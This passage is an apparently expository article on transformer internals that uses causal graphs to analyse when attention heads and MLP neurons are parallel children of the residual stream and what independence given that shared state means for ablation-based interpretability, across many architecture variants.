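# The transformer residual stream as a common cause of parallel attention heads and MLP layers

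## Transformer components and causal graphs: the background

The residual stream is the vector that a transformer language model maintains for each token. The model's two kinds of processing unit, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), take input from this vector and add their output back to it. Many units process the same vector in parallel, such as the heads in one layer or the thousands of neurons in one MLP, and none of these receives another's output. In a causal graph, they are children of one parent, the residual stream, which is a common cause of their outputs.

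This description matters to mechanistic interpretability, which uses a trained network's weights and activity to work out what it computes. Researchers switch off single heads, or compare the activity of neurons across many texts, to infer what each unit does. The reliability of these inferences depends partly on how units that share an input are related.

### The forward pass

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and many later language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and, at each position, computes a score for every token that might come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this computation in a form that interpretability researchers still use. Li and Subramani (2026) start from that description in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*

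The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one column for each vocabulary entry. The lookup gives a vector of some hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the initial state of the residual stream at the token's position. A text of 500 tokens has 500 residual-stream vectors, and the model carries all of them through every layer. Some models also add a code for the position at this stage. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained add position information later, when a head compares one token with another.

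Then come the layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each consists of a set of attention heads followed by an MLP.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. It has four matrices of its own, which can be written Q, K, V and O. From the residual vector xᵢ at position i the head computes a query Qxᵢ, a key Kxᵢ and a value Vxᵢ, all of them short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The query stands for what the head looks for from position i, the key for what a position offers to be matched against, and the value for what the head will copy if the match is good. The dot product of the query at i with the key at j gives a score for that pair. The model discards the scores for positions later than i, and a function called the softmax turns the rest into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The full table of these weights is the attention pattern. The head next forms a weighted average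 of the values,

rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where vⱼ = Vxⱼ,

and the output matrix O expands this short result vector to the full length of the residual stream, so that the model can add it in at position i. A head's output at one position therefore depends on the residual stream at that position and at all the earlier ones.

Unlike an attention head, an MLP layer works on each position separately. An input matrix maps the residual vector to a longer one, typically four times as long. The layer then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the longer vector (in the models that Elhage and colleagues describe, a smooth curve called GeLU), and an output matrix maps the result back to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron, with its own row of the input matrix and its own column of the output matrix. The layer's contribution to the residual stream is therefore again a sum,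 in which each neuron's term is its activity times its output column.

Before each read, the model normalises a copy of the residual vector. It subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which one can fold into the matrices that follow. The division depends on the input, but only through the residual vector that all the heads in the layer already read, so it doesn't let one head influence another.

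After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns each residual vector into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax then converts the logits to probabilities for the next token.

The residual stream does no processing. At every depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the components so far. Li and Subramani count heads and whole MLP layers together and get 234 components for Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 for Qwen3 4B, two small open models. Counting single MLP neurons instead, they get between 229,376 and 350,208 per model for the models they study.

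### Why concatenated heads are a sum

Most presentations of attention, beginning with the original transformer paper by Vaswani and colleagues, concatenate the result vectors of all the heads and multiply them by one large output matrix, rather than giving each head its own. This looks like a joint step in which the heads could mix, so it is fair to ask whether each head literally adds its own output.

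It is an exact identity. Cut the large matrix into vertical blocks O₁, O₂, …, Oₙ, one block for each of the n heads, and write r₁, r₂, …, rₙ for the heads' result vectors at some position. By the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices in blocks,

[O₁ O₂ … Oₙ] · [r₁; r₂; …; rₙ] = O₁r₁ + O₂r₂ + … + Oₙrₙ,

where the semicolons mark vectors stacked on top of one another. A tiny case makes it concrete. Let there be two heads whose result vectors have a single entry each, 2 and 3, and let the large matrix have the columns (1, 0) and (4, 1). Stacking first gives the matrix times (2, 3), which is (14, 3). Taking the heads one at a time gives 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0) and 3 × (4, 1) = (12, 3), and these too add up to (14, 3).

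Elhage and colleagues note that the stacked form is still used because one large multiplication runs faster on hardware than many small ones, but they prefer the sum for understanding the model. The two forms are equal by algebra, whether the weights are trained or random.

They also call the heads "completely independent". The algebra supports this in the sense that no head in the layer takes another's output as an input. It doesn't imply that the heads are statistically independent, which would mean that learning one head's output gives no information about another's. Their outputs may still be correlated across texts. Causal graphs are designed to distinguish the absence of a direct connection from statistical independence.

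### Causal graphs and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with one equation for each variable that has causes inside the model. The equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
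- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The causal graph has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left. Each arrow runs from a parent to its child, and a variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forward. Variables without an equation, such as the position of the knob, get their values from outside. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3 (high), the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

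The rule for interventions makes the equations causal, rather than just a summary of which values go together. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. If we intervene to set the flame to 1, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the change travels only forward along the arrows. Someone who only observed a low flame would instead conclude that the gas was probably low.

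A transformer fits this scheme unusually well because its code and weights are the equations, whereas the equations in medicine or economics are conjectures. Anyone who has the weights can replace an equation and run the model again. Interpretability researchers routinely do this and call it ablation. Li and Subramani write it in causal notation as an intervention that sets the activity of chosen components to zero.

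We still have to choose which variables to include in the graph. Li and Subramani treat the heads and MLPs as the nodes of a directed acyclic graph (arrows, but no loops) and the residual stream as the wiring between them, so a component can have an arrow to any later one its output can reach. The residual stream can also be drawn as a node between the earlier components and the later ones. Both graphs are legitimate because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whether one thing is a *direct* cause of another depends on the set of variables in the model. When the residual stream is a node, heads in the same layer are children of the same parent, though specifying exactly which components share a parent takes more care.

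### Three kinds of path

Two variables in a causal graph may be connected by a path, a chain of arrows that can be followed in either direction. Correlation between them depends on how the arrows meet at each variable along the path. The arrows can meet in only three ways, which *Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with examples from student life.

A mediator is the middle variable in a causal chain. As finals week approaches, more students stay on campus, and the bubble-tea shop sells more. The date and sales are correlated, but among days with the same number of students on campus, knowing the date does not help predict sales.

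A common cause has arrows going out to both sides. A heavy courseload leads students to drink more coffee and also lowers their grades. Caffeine and grades are then correlated although neither affects the other, and among students with the same courseload the correlation vanishes. (Zhang and colleagues use the epidemiologists' word, confounder.)

A collider is a variable in a causal graph with two arrows pointing into it. For example, procrastination and test anxiety both lower exam grades. If they are otherwise unrelated, then across the whole student body, knowing that someone procrastinates doesn't help predict whether they have test anxiety. But among students with low grades, someone who never procrastinates must have done badly for some other reason, so they are more likely to have test anxiety. Holding a collider fixed therefore creates a correlation between its causes, whereas holding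 a mediator or a common cause fixed removes a correlation. Transformers contain many colliders because the outputs of many components add into a single vector.

The d-separation rule combines the three cases. It applies to two variables and a set Z of other variables whose values are held fixed. Z blocks a path between the two variables if the path contains a mediator or common cause in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path, it d-separates the two variables.

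The rule is usually justified using probability, but Zhang and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that it is equivalent to a condition stated only in terms of functions and values. Roughly, one changes the first variable, restores any member of Z that the change disturbed, and checks whether the second variable can ever end up different. In their collider example, a variable w equals 1 exactly when u and v differ. If w has to stay at 1 and u moves from 0 to 1, one way to restore w is to move v from 1 to 0. So u and v constrain each other once w is fixed.

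### Reichenbach's principle and the causal Markov condition

Philosophers were inferring causes from correlations before these graphs existed. Hans Reichenbach did so in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death, where he wrote, "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause" (quoted in Hofer-Szabó, *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*). For example, when both lamps in a room go out at once, people look for a blown fuse.

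Suppose two events A and B happen together more often than they would if they were independent, so that p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B), and neither causes the other. According to Reichenbach's principle, an earlier event C then causes both and "screens off" A from B, meaning that A and B are independent among the cases where C happened and among the cases where it did not.

Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose two leading actors tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to this example, supposing that the food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights,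 but both are ill on 7.3%. On bad-food nights alone, the probability that both are ill is 0.64, or 0.8 × 0.8, so one actor's illness gives no information about the other's.

This works only if C captures everything the two have in common. If they share a second common cause, they remain correlated among cases that agree on C. The same happens if C has many values but is recorded only as high or low. Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, finds Reichenbach unclear on a related point, because his "screening off" sometimes requires independence at every value of the common cause and sometimes only at particular values. Later work has settled on the first reading.

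Philosophers dispute whether the principle is true without exception. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process yields a useful chemical with probability 0.8, and a pollutant on exactly the same occasions. Starting the process is the common cause, but it does not screen off the products from each other, since they appear together with probability 0.8 rather than the 0.64 expected if they were independent given the process. Clark Glymour replied that nobody has found such a factory. The dispute hardly matters for a transformer, because the example needs an irreducibly chancy process, and a forward pass (rounding aside) is not one.

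The causal Markov condition is the modern successor of Reichenbach's principle. Under this condition, once the values of a variable's parents are known, only its descendants can give further information about it. The general form of Reichenbach's principle follows from this condition. Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that the condition holds whenever each variable is a function of its parents and an error term, and the error terms are independent of one another. The error terms represent causes left out of the graph.

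The condition implies that certain variables are independent given others, but never that any two are correlated. Inferring correlation from a graph requires a further assumption, called faithfulness, that the only independencies present are those the graph implies. By itself, then, the condition allows two children of a shared parent to be correlated but doesn't guarantee that they are.

### Where the probability comes from

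The discussion so far uses probabilities, but a trained transformer has none until the final softmax. The weights and the input text fix the value of every query, attention weight, neuron and logit. When a chatbot gives different answers to the same question, it is usually because the software picks each next token at random from the model's output probabilities after the forward pass.

The components of a transformer can be correlated in the same sense as the variables in any deterministic causal model. The values that come from outside the model determine all the others, so a probability distribution over the outside values induces one over everything else. In a transformer, the outside values are the input tokens. Two heads are correlated, relative to a collection of texts, if their outputs vary together across those texts.

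The correlation between two components' outputs therefore depends on both the model and the dataset. For example, a residual stream might hold only two numbers, with one component that outputs the first and another that outputs the second. The outputs are perfectly correlated on a dataset where the two numbers are always equal, but independent on one where each number is 0 or 1 and all four combinations are equally common. The weights and the causal graph are the same in both cases, and intervening on one component does not change the other's output on either dataset.

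Correlations also depend on how the data are sampled. Elliott Sober observed that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so their yearly records are correlated, though nobody thinks the two are causally linked. Successive years are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, and neither are successive positions in a single document, where the topic and language persist from one token to the next.

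An attention head's inputs fully determine its output, unlike the variables in the systems for which people devised these tools. In the troupe, each actor's constitution also affects whether they fall ill after eating the bad food. The error terms in Pearl and Verma's theorem represent such individual differences, and an attention head has none. The Markov condition still holds, but it is less clear whether it is useful here. The graph alone also doesn't determine whether the effect of removing one head depends on what its neighbours are doing.

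## Which components read the same state

Two components are parallel if they read the same residual-stream state and no directed path runs from one to the other. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of graph as Li and Subramani, with the residual stream as wiring. The graph shows that no path joins two heads in the same layer, but it doesn't show which state each component reads. That depends on the layer's equations, which differ between models.

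### Attention before the MLP or beside it

Write x for the residual stream at the start of a layer, with one vector xᵢ for each position i, and leave out the normalisation before each read. Most current language models, including GPT-2 and the Llama family, use a sequential block. In the notation of the previous section, the equations that Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give for it are

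y = x + Σₕ Headₕ(x)

x′ = y + MLP(y),

where the sum runs over the layer's heads and x′ is the stream that the next layer receives. Every head takes x as its input and no head's equation contains another head's output, so the heads are parallel. The MLP takes y, which already includes what the heads wrote. Each head is therefore a cause of the MLP in its own layer, and an intervention on the head changes the MLP's input.

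The parallel block has a single equation:

x′ = x + Σₕ Headₕ(x) + MLP(x).

In a parallel block, the MLP reads the residual stream as it was before attention, so it reads the same state as the heads in its layer. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and Google's PaLM use this block, as does Pythia, a family of small models popular in interpretability research. A finding about how GPT-2's heads affect the MLP in their own layer therefore has no counterpart in Pythia.

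Engineers adopted the parallel block for speed. When several chips each hold a slice of a layer's matrices, every addition to the residual stream requires a round of communication between them. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) explains that adding the attention and MLP outputs together first saves one round, and cites a 15% throughput gain in the code behind GPT-J, with comparable loss early in training. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) adds that PaLM can merge the MLP's input matrix with the query matrix into one larger multiplication. This is possible only because the MLP doesn't have to wait for attention to finish.

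In GPT-J, attention and the MLP read the same normalised copy of x. Because of a coding oversight, GPT-NeoX-20B makes two copies with separate learned scales. The developers noticed too late to restart training, but later small-scale experiments showed no difference in performance. The causal relation is the same in both models because each copy is a function of x alone.

It is less clear how much the order matters in practice. *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers* (2023) attributes the success of the parallel design partly to the small size of attention's output relative to the stream, which makes x and y nearly equal. That would suggest that heads affect the MLP only weakly in sequential models as well, though length is a poor guide to influence because a neuron responds to the stream's component along its own input row. A short vector along that row can change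 the neuron's activity more than a long one at right angles to it.

### Neurons, gates and experts

All the neurons of one MLP at one position read the same vector (yᵢ in a sequential block, xᵢ in a parallel one), so they are parallel in both designs.

Many recent models have gated MLPs, of which the commonest kind is SwiGLU. A gated neuron has two input rows, g and u, and its activity in a sequential block is

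a = f(g · yᵢ) × (u · yᵢ),

where f is a smooth nonlinear function. Li and Subramani count neurons at the point just before the output matrix, which makes the whole product one neuron. On that definition gated neurons are parallel just as ordinary ones are, because both factors are functions of yᵢ. A researcher who treats the factors as separate nodes gets twice as many parallel components, and each product is then a collider with its two factors as parents.

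Mixture-of-experts models divide the MLP into many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert from the residual stream and runs only the few with the highest scores, so whether one expert runs depends on the others' scores. The routing decision is a common cause of activity in different experts and is itself a function of the state they share, but it does not create a path between their neurons.

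*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an exception. In the first several layers of these models, a fixed hash function selects the experts using the token's identity instead of the stream. The token is then a second parent of every neuron in each of these layers. If two different tokens could lead to the same residual vector, holding that vector fixed would not be enough to determine the neurons' activity.

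### What heads read at other positions

An MLP neuron at position i has one parent, the residual vector at that position, while an attention head there also reads the residual vectors at every earlier position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this difference.

When a model processes "the cat slept" and "the dog slept", the residual stream entering the first layer at the third position encodes only "slept", so x₃ is the same in both texts. Two heads in that layer that attend to the noun still write different vectors at the third position for "cat" and "dog", so across many such texts their outputs vary together although x₃ never changes. A researcher who held only x₃ fixed would find this correlation and might suspect that one head influences the other, when its source is x₂. The shared state of a layer's heads at position i is therefore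 the whole set x₁, …, xᵢ.

Some layers read less than this. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, 50 of the 60 layers use a sliding window of 1,024 tokens (*Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, 2026), so heads in those layers share at most 1,024 vectors, however long the text. Most layers of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 instead use a form of linear attention, which *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes as a recurrent state of fixed size with a gate for forgetting. That state keeps only a summary of the streams at earlier positions, but it still depends on them, so they remain parents of the head.

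The table below lists the possible pairs of components, each at a particular position, assuming full attention to earlier positions. Position k comes before position i.

| Pair | Sequential block | Parallel block |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads, same layer, both at i | Parallel, both read x₁, …, xᵢ | Parallel, both read x₁, …, xᵢ |
| Two heads, same layer, at k and i | No path; both read x₁, …, xₖ, and the head at i also reads the rest | As in the sequential block |
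| Head and neuron, same layer, both at i | The head is a cause of the neuron | Parallel; both read xᵢ, and the head also reads earlier positions |
| Head at i and neuron at k, same layer | No path; the neuron reads yₖ, which no head reads | No path; both read xₖ |
| Two neurons, same MLP, both at i | Parallel, both read yᵢ | Parallel, both read xᵢ |
| Two neurons, same MLP, at k and i | No path; they read different vectors | No path; they read different vectors |
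| Two components in different layers, both at i | The earlier one is a cause of the later one | The earlier one is a cause of the later one |
| Component at i and one in a later layer at k | No path, because attention never reads later positions | No path, for the same reason |

Several pairs have no path between them but are not parallel. For example, two neurons at different positions read different vectors, but they can be correlated simply because those vectors have common ancestors, such as the embeddings of earlier tokens. Researchers often treat a head as one unit across all positions. In that case, the entries for a head and a neuron both at i determine how a layer's heads relate to its MLP. The heads are causes of the MLP in a sequential model and parallel to it in a parallel model.

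Earlier layers can have a large influence on later ones. *Beyond Importance* (2026) separates two routes from an early component to the output: directly along the residual stream, and through later heads and MLPs. In a factual recall experiment, the researchers swapped the first MLP's output between the prompts in each of 500 matched pairs, then clamped the late layers. The clamp recovered 82% of the variance, and the late MLPs made a larger unique contribution (0.57) than late attention (0.17).

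### Residual stream primacy

Liang and colleagues call the general principle behind these relations residual stream primacy. Their proposition is that the residual stream is a running sum and the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. They use it to classify methods for estimating a model's uncertainty.

The proposition applies to a standard transformer that normalises before each read, and it counts that normalisation as part of the component. Each component must read the current stream and add its output back. The MLP must process positions separately, and the heads may read only the current position and earlier ones. Under these assumptions, the conclusion follows from the layer's equations, so it describes a design and needs no experiment to support it. It does not imply that any given pair of components is parallel. A head in layer 3 and a head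 in layer 30 both read the residual stream, but the layer 3 head has already changed what the layer 30 head reads.

Liang and colleagues extend the proposition to parallel blocks, sliding windows, mixture-of-experts layers and the common schemes for sharing keys and values between heads. They leave open whether it holds when layers share keys and values with one another, or when several streams or a weighted combination of layer outputs replace the single running sum. Architectures with these features are no longer rare, and by late 2026 they included DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and the two smallest Gemma 4 models.

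Components can also have inputs from outside the stream. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor model with two memory modules, called Engram, that look up stored vectors by hashing runs of two to four tokens. The tokens determine which vector a module retrieves, and the stream helps determine how much of that vector the module lets through. The proposition's claim about communication between components may well still hold, since the token text is an input to the model and not a component. However, a complete list of the module's parents must include the tokens.

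### Shared keys, values and compressed vectors

In the standard design, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. Storing keys and values for every earlier token takes a lot of memory, so most large models now reduce the amount stored by having heads share them. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) defines grouped-query attention as giving each group of query heads one key matrix and one value matrix. Gemma 4 31B has 32 query heads in each layer. Each set of keys and values is shared by two heads in the sliding-window layers (16 sets per layer) and by eight in the global layers (4 sets per layer). The global layers also reuse the keys as values, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

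The shared keys and values are a nearer common parent of the heads in a group, lying between the residual stream and the heads' outputs. They are functions of the stream, so they add no information that the shared state lacked. But they do tie the heads more closely together. For two heads a and b in one group, the result vectors at position i are

rᵢᵃ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼᵃ vⱼ and rᵢᵇ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼᵇ vⱼ,

with the same vⱼ in both. The heads can differ only in how they weight these vectors and in their output matrices, and if their attention patterns coincide, their result vectors are identical. An intervention on one of the shared keys in a global layer of Gemma 4 31B also changes the attention scores of eight heads at once. To change the key for just one of them, a researcher would have to split a variable that the model computes only once.

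Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, extends the sharing to a whole layer. The model compresses the residual vector at each position into a short latent vector, then expands it into keys and values for all the heads. In Kimi-VL, according to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), the stored vector has 576 entries per token, including a small part that carries position information. Everything the layer's heads get from an earlier token passes through those 576 numbers. All the heads' outputs at position i therefore depend only on the stored vectors up to i and the residual vector xᵢ, which supplies the queries. Together these are a smaller set of variables than the full shared state.

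*Motif 3* (2026) combines latent attention with subtraction between heads. The layer has "signal" heads and fewer "noise" heads, and subtracts a scaled noise output from each signal output, using the same noise head for several signal heads. One could describe the noise head as a cause of those signal heads' final outputs. Because subtraction is linear, one could also describe it as a parallel component that makes its own negative contribution. Both descriptions give the same layer output, but ablating "a signal head" means something different in each.

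DeepSeek-V4 has more common parents within a layer than any of these. It merges the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one compressed entry, and every head in the layer uses that entry as both key and value. All the heads' queries come from one compressed query vector. In about half the layers, a separate scoring module also selects which compressed entries the current token may attend to, and every head uses the same selection. The heads still differ in their attention weights over the selected entries. The output step projects groups of heads to intermediate vectors before a final projection, but both projections are linear, so each head's contribution remains a separate term in a sum.

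Sharing keys and values across layers changes which states are a head's parents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and in the upper 20 the keys and values for distant tokens come from the state after layer 20. A head in layer 30 thus has at least two residual-stream states among its parents. It uses the current state for its query and for nearby tokens, and the state after layer 20 for the rest of the context. Heads in layers 25 and 30 share a parent but are not parallel, because the head in layer 25 can still affect the query of the one in layer 30. However, the head in layer 25 can no longer change the keys and values that later layers use to read its token position from far away. Gemma 4's two smallest models also share keys and values across layers, in 20 of 35 layers in one and 18 of 42 in the other.

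### Normalisation after the heads' outputs are summed

Normalising before a read leaves heads parallel, but Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 also normalise the output of each attention layer and each MLP before adding it to the stream. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises the output instead of the input. Write uₕ for the vector that head h would have added in a standard model. With this second normalisation, its net contribution is

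γ ⊙ uₕ / rms(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ),

where rms is the root mean square of a vector's entries and γ is a learned scale applied entry by entry. The divisor contains every head in the layer.

Suppose that a layer has two heads with outputs (3, 0) and (0, 4), and that γ is 1 throughout. Their sum is (3, 4), whose root mean square is about 3.54, so the first head's net contribution is (3, 0)/3.54, or about (0.85, 0). If a researcher sets the second head's output to zero, the root mean square of the sum falls to about 2.12, and the first head's net contribution rises to about (1.41, 0), even though its output is still (3, 0).

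Whether the heads are still parallel depends on which quantity counts as a head's output. The vectors uₕ remain parallel, since none of them is an input to another. But each net contribution depends on all the heads in the layer, so zeroing one head changes them all. Li and Subramani's ablations include Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 models, where zeroing a head also rescales what the other heads in the layer add.

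*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) normalises even earlier, scaling the concatenated result vectors of its heads to a fixed length before multiplying them by the output matrix. When one head's result grows, the others' shares therefore shrink. In Gemma, the direction of the heads' outputs also matters, because two outputs that nearly cancel leave a short sum, and dividing by its size enlarges the contributions of the remaining heads. Dory1.0-4B also scales the activities of all the neurons in an MLP layer together before the output matrix, so a strongly active neuron reduces the contribution of every other neuron in the layer, although no neuron takes another's activity as an input.

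### Several streams in place of one

Hyper-connections replace the residual vector at each position with n vectors of the same length, the rows of a matrix X. A layer F, which may be an attention layer or an MLP, updates them by the rule

X′ = B X + C F(A X).

The row A forms a weighted sum of the n streams, so F receives a single vector of the usual size at each position. The column C distributes the output over the streams, and the square matrix B mixes the old streams with one another. DeepSeek-V4 computes all three from X for each token. It also restricts B to non-negative matrices whose rows and columns each sum to one, because deep stacks of unconstrained hyper-connections often became numerically unstable in training. *mHC* (2025) introduced this constraint, and Motif 3 uses it too.

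The heads of one layer remain parallel under this rule because they all read AX, at the current position and at earlier ones. AX is a closer common parent than the full matrix X. The MLP that follows has its own A, so it reads a different mixture. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes the coefficients in A from the previous step's state, which halves the memory traffic of the original implementation, but its heads still all receive the same mixed vector. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream and do not transfer directly to models with several.

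Trained models may be closer to having a single residual stream than the equation suggests. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) measured how language models with hyper-connections use their streams. After an early phase, B often stayed close to the identity matrix, so the streams exchanged little, and most of the signal and interpretable features collected in one dominant stream. Initializing the streams differently from one another reduced this concentration and improved performance. The collapse therefore results from training from a symmetric start, and later models may avoid it.

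A newer variant changes which heads share an input. *GHC* (2026) identifies the single vector AX as a bottleneck and divides each layer into parallel groups with a wider connection to the streams. Heads in different groups can then read different mixtures, and the variable they share is the full set of streams. In the experiments, going from four streams to eight reduced loss further with groups, while the single-vector baseline stagnated.

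Kimi K3 has 93 layers grouped into 8 blocks. Each attention layer and each MLP reads a weighted combination of the current block's running sum, the summaries of completed blocks and the original embedding, instead of a single running sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that each combination includes at most nine vectors, and that separate learned queries set the weights for attention and for the MLP. The heads in a layer all read the same combination, so they are still parallel. But the MLP in that layer can give an earlier block more weight than the heads did, so the difference between their inputs is no longer just what the heads added.

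## What independence given the shared state means

"Two parallel components are independent given their shared state" can mean three things. The interventional claim is that changing one component's output leaves the other's unchanged. The statistical claim is that, among inputs that produce the same shared state, one output carries no information about the other. The graphical claim is that fixing the shared state blocks every path by which a change in one component could reach the other, whatever functions they compute. All three are true of parallel components, but for different reasons, and the statistical claim is nearly trivial.

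A small example shows the difference. Suppose that the shared state consists of two numbers, s and t, which vary independently across a dataset, with mean 0 and variances 4 and 1. Two parallel components output a = s + t and b = s − t. The simplest such dataset has four equally common texts:

| Text | s | t | a = s + t | b = s − t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
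| 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Each output has variance 4 + 1 = 5. Their covariance is 4 − 1 = 3, because s moves them in the same direction and t moves them in opposite directions. The correlation is 3/5 = 0.6. The same reasoning, with more terms, applies to MLP neurons.

### Changing one output

If a researcher sets a to 0 on text 1, b stays at 1 because the equation for b contains only s and t, and the intervention replaces only the equation for a. The same is true for any other replacement value, including the value of a on a different text, which resampling ablation uses. The argument involves no probabilities, so it holds for every input and any weights.

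By contrast, observing a = 3 identifies text 1, so b must be 1. If we set a to 3 on all four texts, b still takes its four values equally often.

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) used this property in *Neural Network Attributions* to measure how much each input of a network affects its output. They treat a feedforward network as a structural causal model in which each neuron is a function of the previous layer, then substitute the equations into one another until only inputs and outputs remain. In the reduced graph, no input causes another. They prove that intervening on one input d-separates it from all the others, because the intervention removes the arrows into that input and every remaining path runs through an output, which is a collider. The other inputs therefore keep the means and covariances they had in the training data.

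To estimate the average output when input i has the value α, they use the approximation

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ tr(H C).

Here f is the network's function and "do" marks an intervention. μ is the vector of input means, with the i-th entry replaced by α. H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at μ, C is the inputs' covariance matrix with its i-th row and column set to zero, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose a later unit computes y = a × b from the two outputs above. If we intervene to set a to 3, the formula gives an average y of 0, which is correct because b still averages 0. However, on the text where a is 3 without intervention, y is 3.

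The method's calculation requires only that no input causes another, so the inputs don't have to be independent. Parallel components meet this requirement, even though their outputs are usually correlated. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as assuming independent inputs, and one of the method's proofs does give each input its own independent noise term. But the main text allows the inputs to share a hidden cause, as neighbouring pixels in an image often do, and the matrix C would be diagonal if they were independent.

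Reddy and colleagues object instead that the network's graph can differ from the world's. Socioeconomic status affects education, education affects a person's job, and all three affect income. A standard network that predicts income from the other three has no arrows between its inputs, so status has no indirect effect through education in the network. They therefore add trainable connections between the inputs. The interventional claim about transformer components is likewise limited to the model's graph. Two heads that track a person's education and status are parallel in the model, even if education and status are closely linked in society.

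The claim also covers only one forward pass. When a chatbot writes text, each token it produces becomes an input to the next pass, so ablating a head at one step can change the token, which can then change every component at later steps. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had this problem with recurrent networks that take their own outputs as inputs. For a network trained on flight-recorder data, they had to simulate every flight again after the intervention and compute new means and covariances.

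### Fixing the whole state

On every text where s = 2 and t = 1, a is 3 and b is 1. Within these texts, a and b are independent because the probability that a = 3 and b = 1 is 1, which equals the product of their separate probabilities, 1 × 1. Their correlation is undefined because neither varies.

*Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) gives the general result that a set of known variables determines another variable if and only if that variable is then independent of everything in the network, including itself. The whole shared state determines a head's output, so once that state is fixed, the output is independent of the outputs of neighbouring heads, of the logits at its position, and of a head ten layers later whose input it changes. This independence is no evidence that two components are parallel, because components in sequence have it too. It would also be hard to test on data, because texts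 that agree exactly on a whole set of long vectors will almost always be copies of the same text.

The claim that the components are statistically independent given the shared state is informative only if they have some randomness of their own. Reichenbach's two actors do, so it is informative to learn that their illnesses are independent on nights when the food is bad.

Shen and Cremers (2020), in *A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks*, supply the missing randomness by reinterpreting the network as a layered chain graph, in which every neuron is a random variable whose distribution depends on the layers that feed it. Neurons in the same layer are conditionally independent given those layers, so the probability of a full set of values is the product of the neurons' conditional probabilities. If the neurons take the values 0 and 1, the sigmoid function gives the probability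 of a 1. If the shared state gives two neurons probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, both are 1 with probability 0.24, and learning that one is 1 doesn't change the probability for the other.

An ordinary network passes on the numbers 0.8 and 0.3 instead of drawing these random values. Shen and Cremers show that this approximates the averages in the random network, and is accurate when the weights are small or the functions involved are already close to linear. They dismiss the alternative, a graph with deterministic hidden nodes, as "an atypical degenerate regime". But a researcher records deterministic values from a trained model, so conditional independence in the chain graph describes imagined random neurons, not the recorded activity. Their formula for a neuron's input also has fixed weights, which suits an MLP neuron better than an attention head, whose attention weights depend on the text.

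Real networks have private noise when they are trained with dropout, which sets each unit's output to zero at random with a fixed probability. Shen and Cremers represent dropout as an extra random variable for each unit. At a dropout rate of 10%, ignoring the usual rescaling, the state s = 2, t = 1 gives a = 3 with probability 0.9 and a = 0 otherwise. Independently, it gives b = 1 with probability 0.9 and b = 0 otherwise. A trained model normally runs without dropout, so its components' outputs are constants again once the state is fixed.

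### Fixing part of the state

Researchers seldom hold a whole residual stream fixed. Instead, they may group texts by a concept, such as whether a sentence is plural, or by the output of a probe (a small model that predicts a concept from the stream). They may also group texts by the strength of one feature, usually a direction in the stream that seems to represent some property. Each of these captures part of the shared state.

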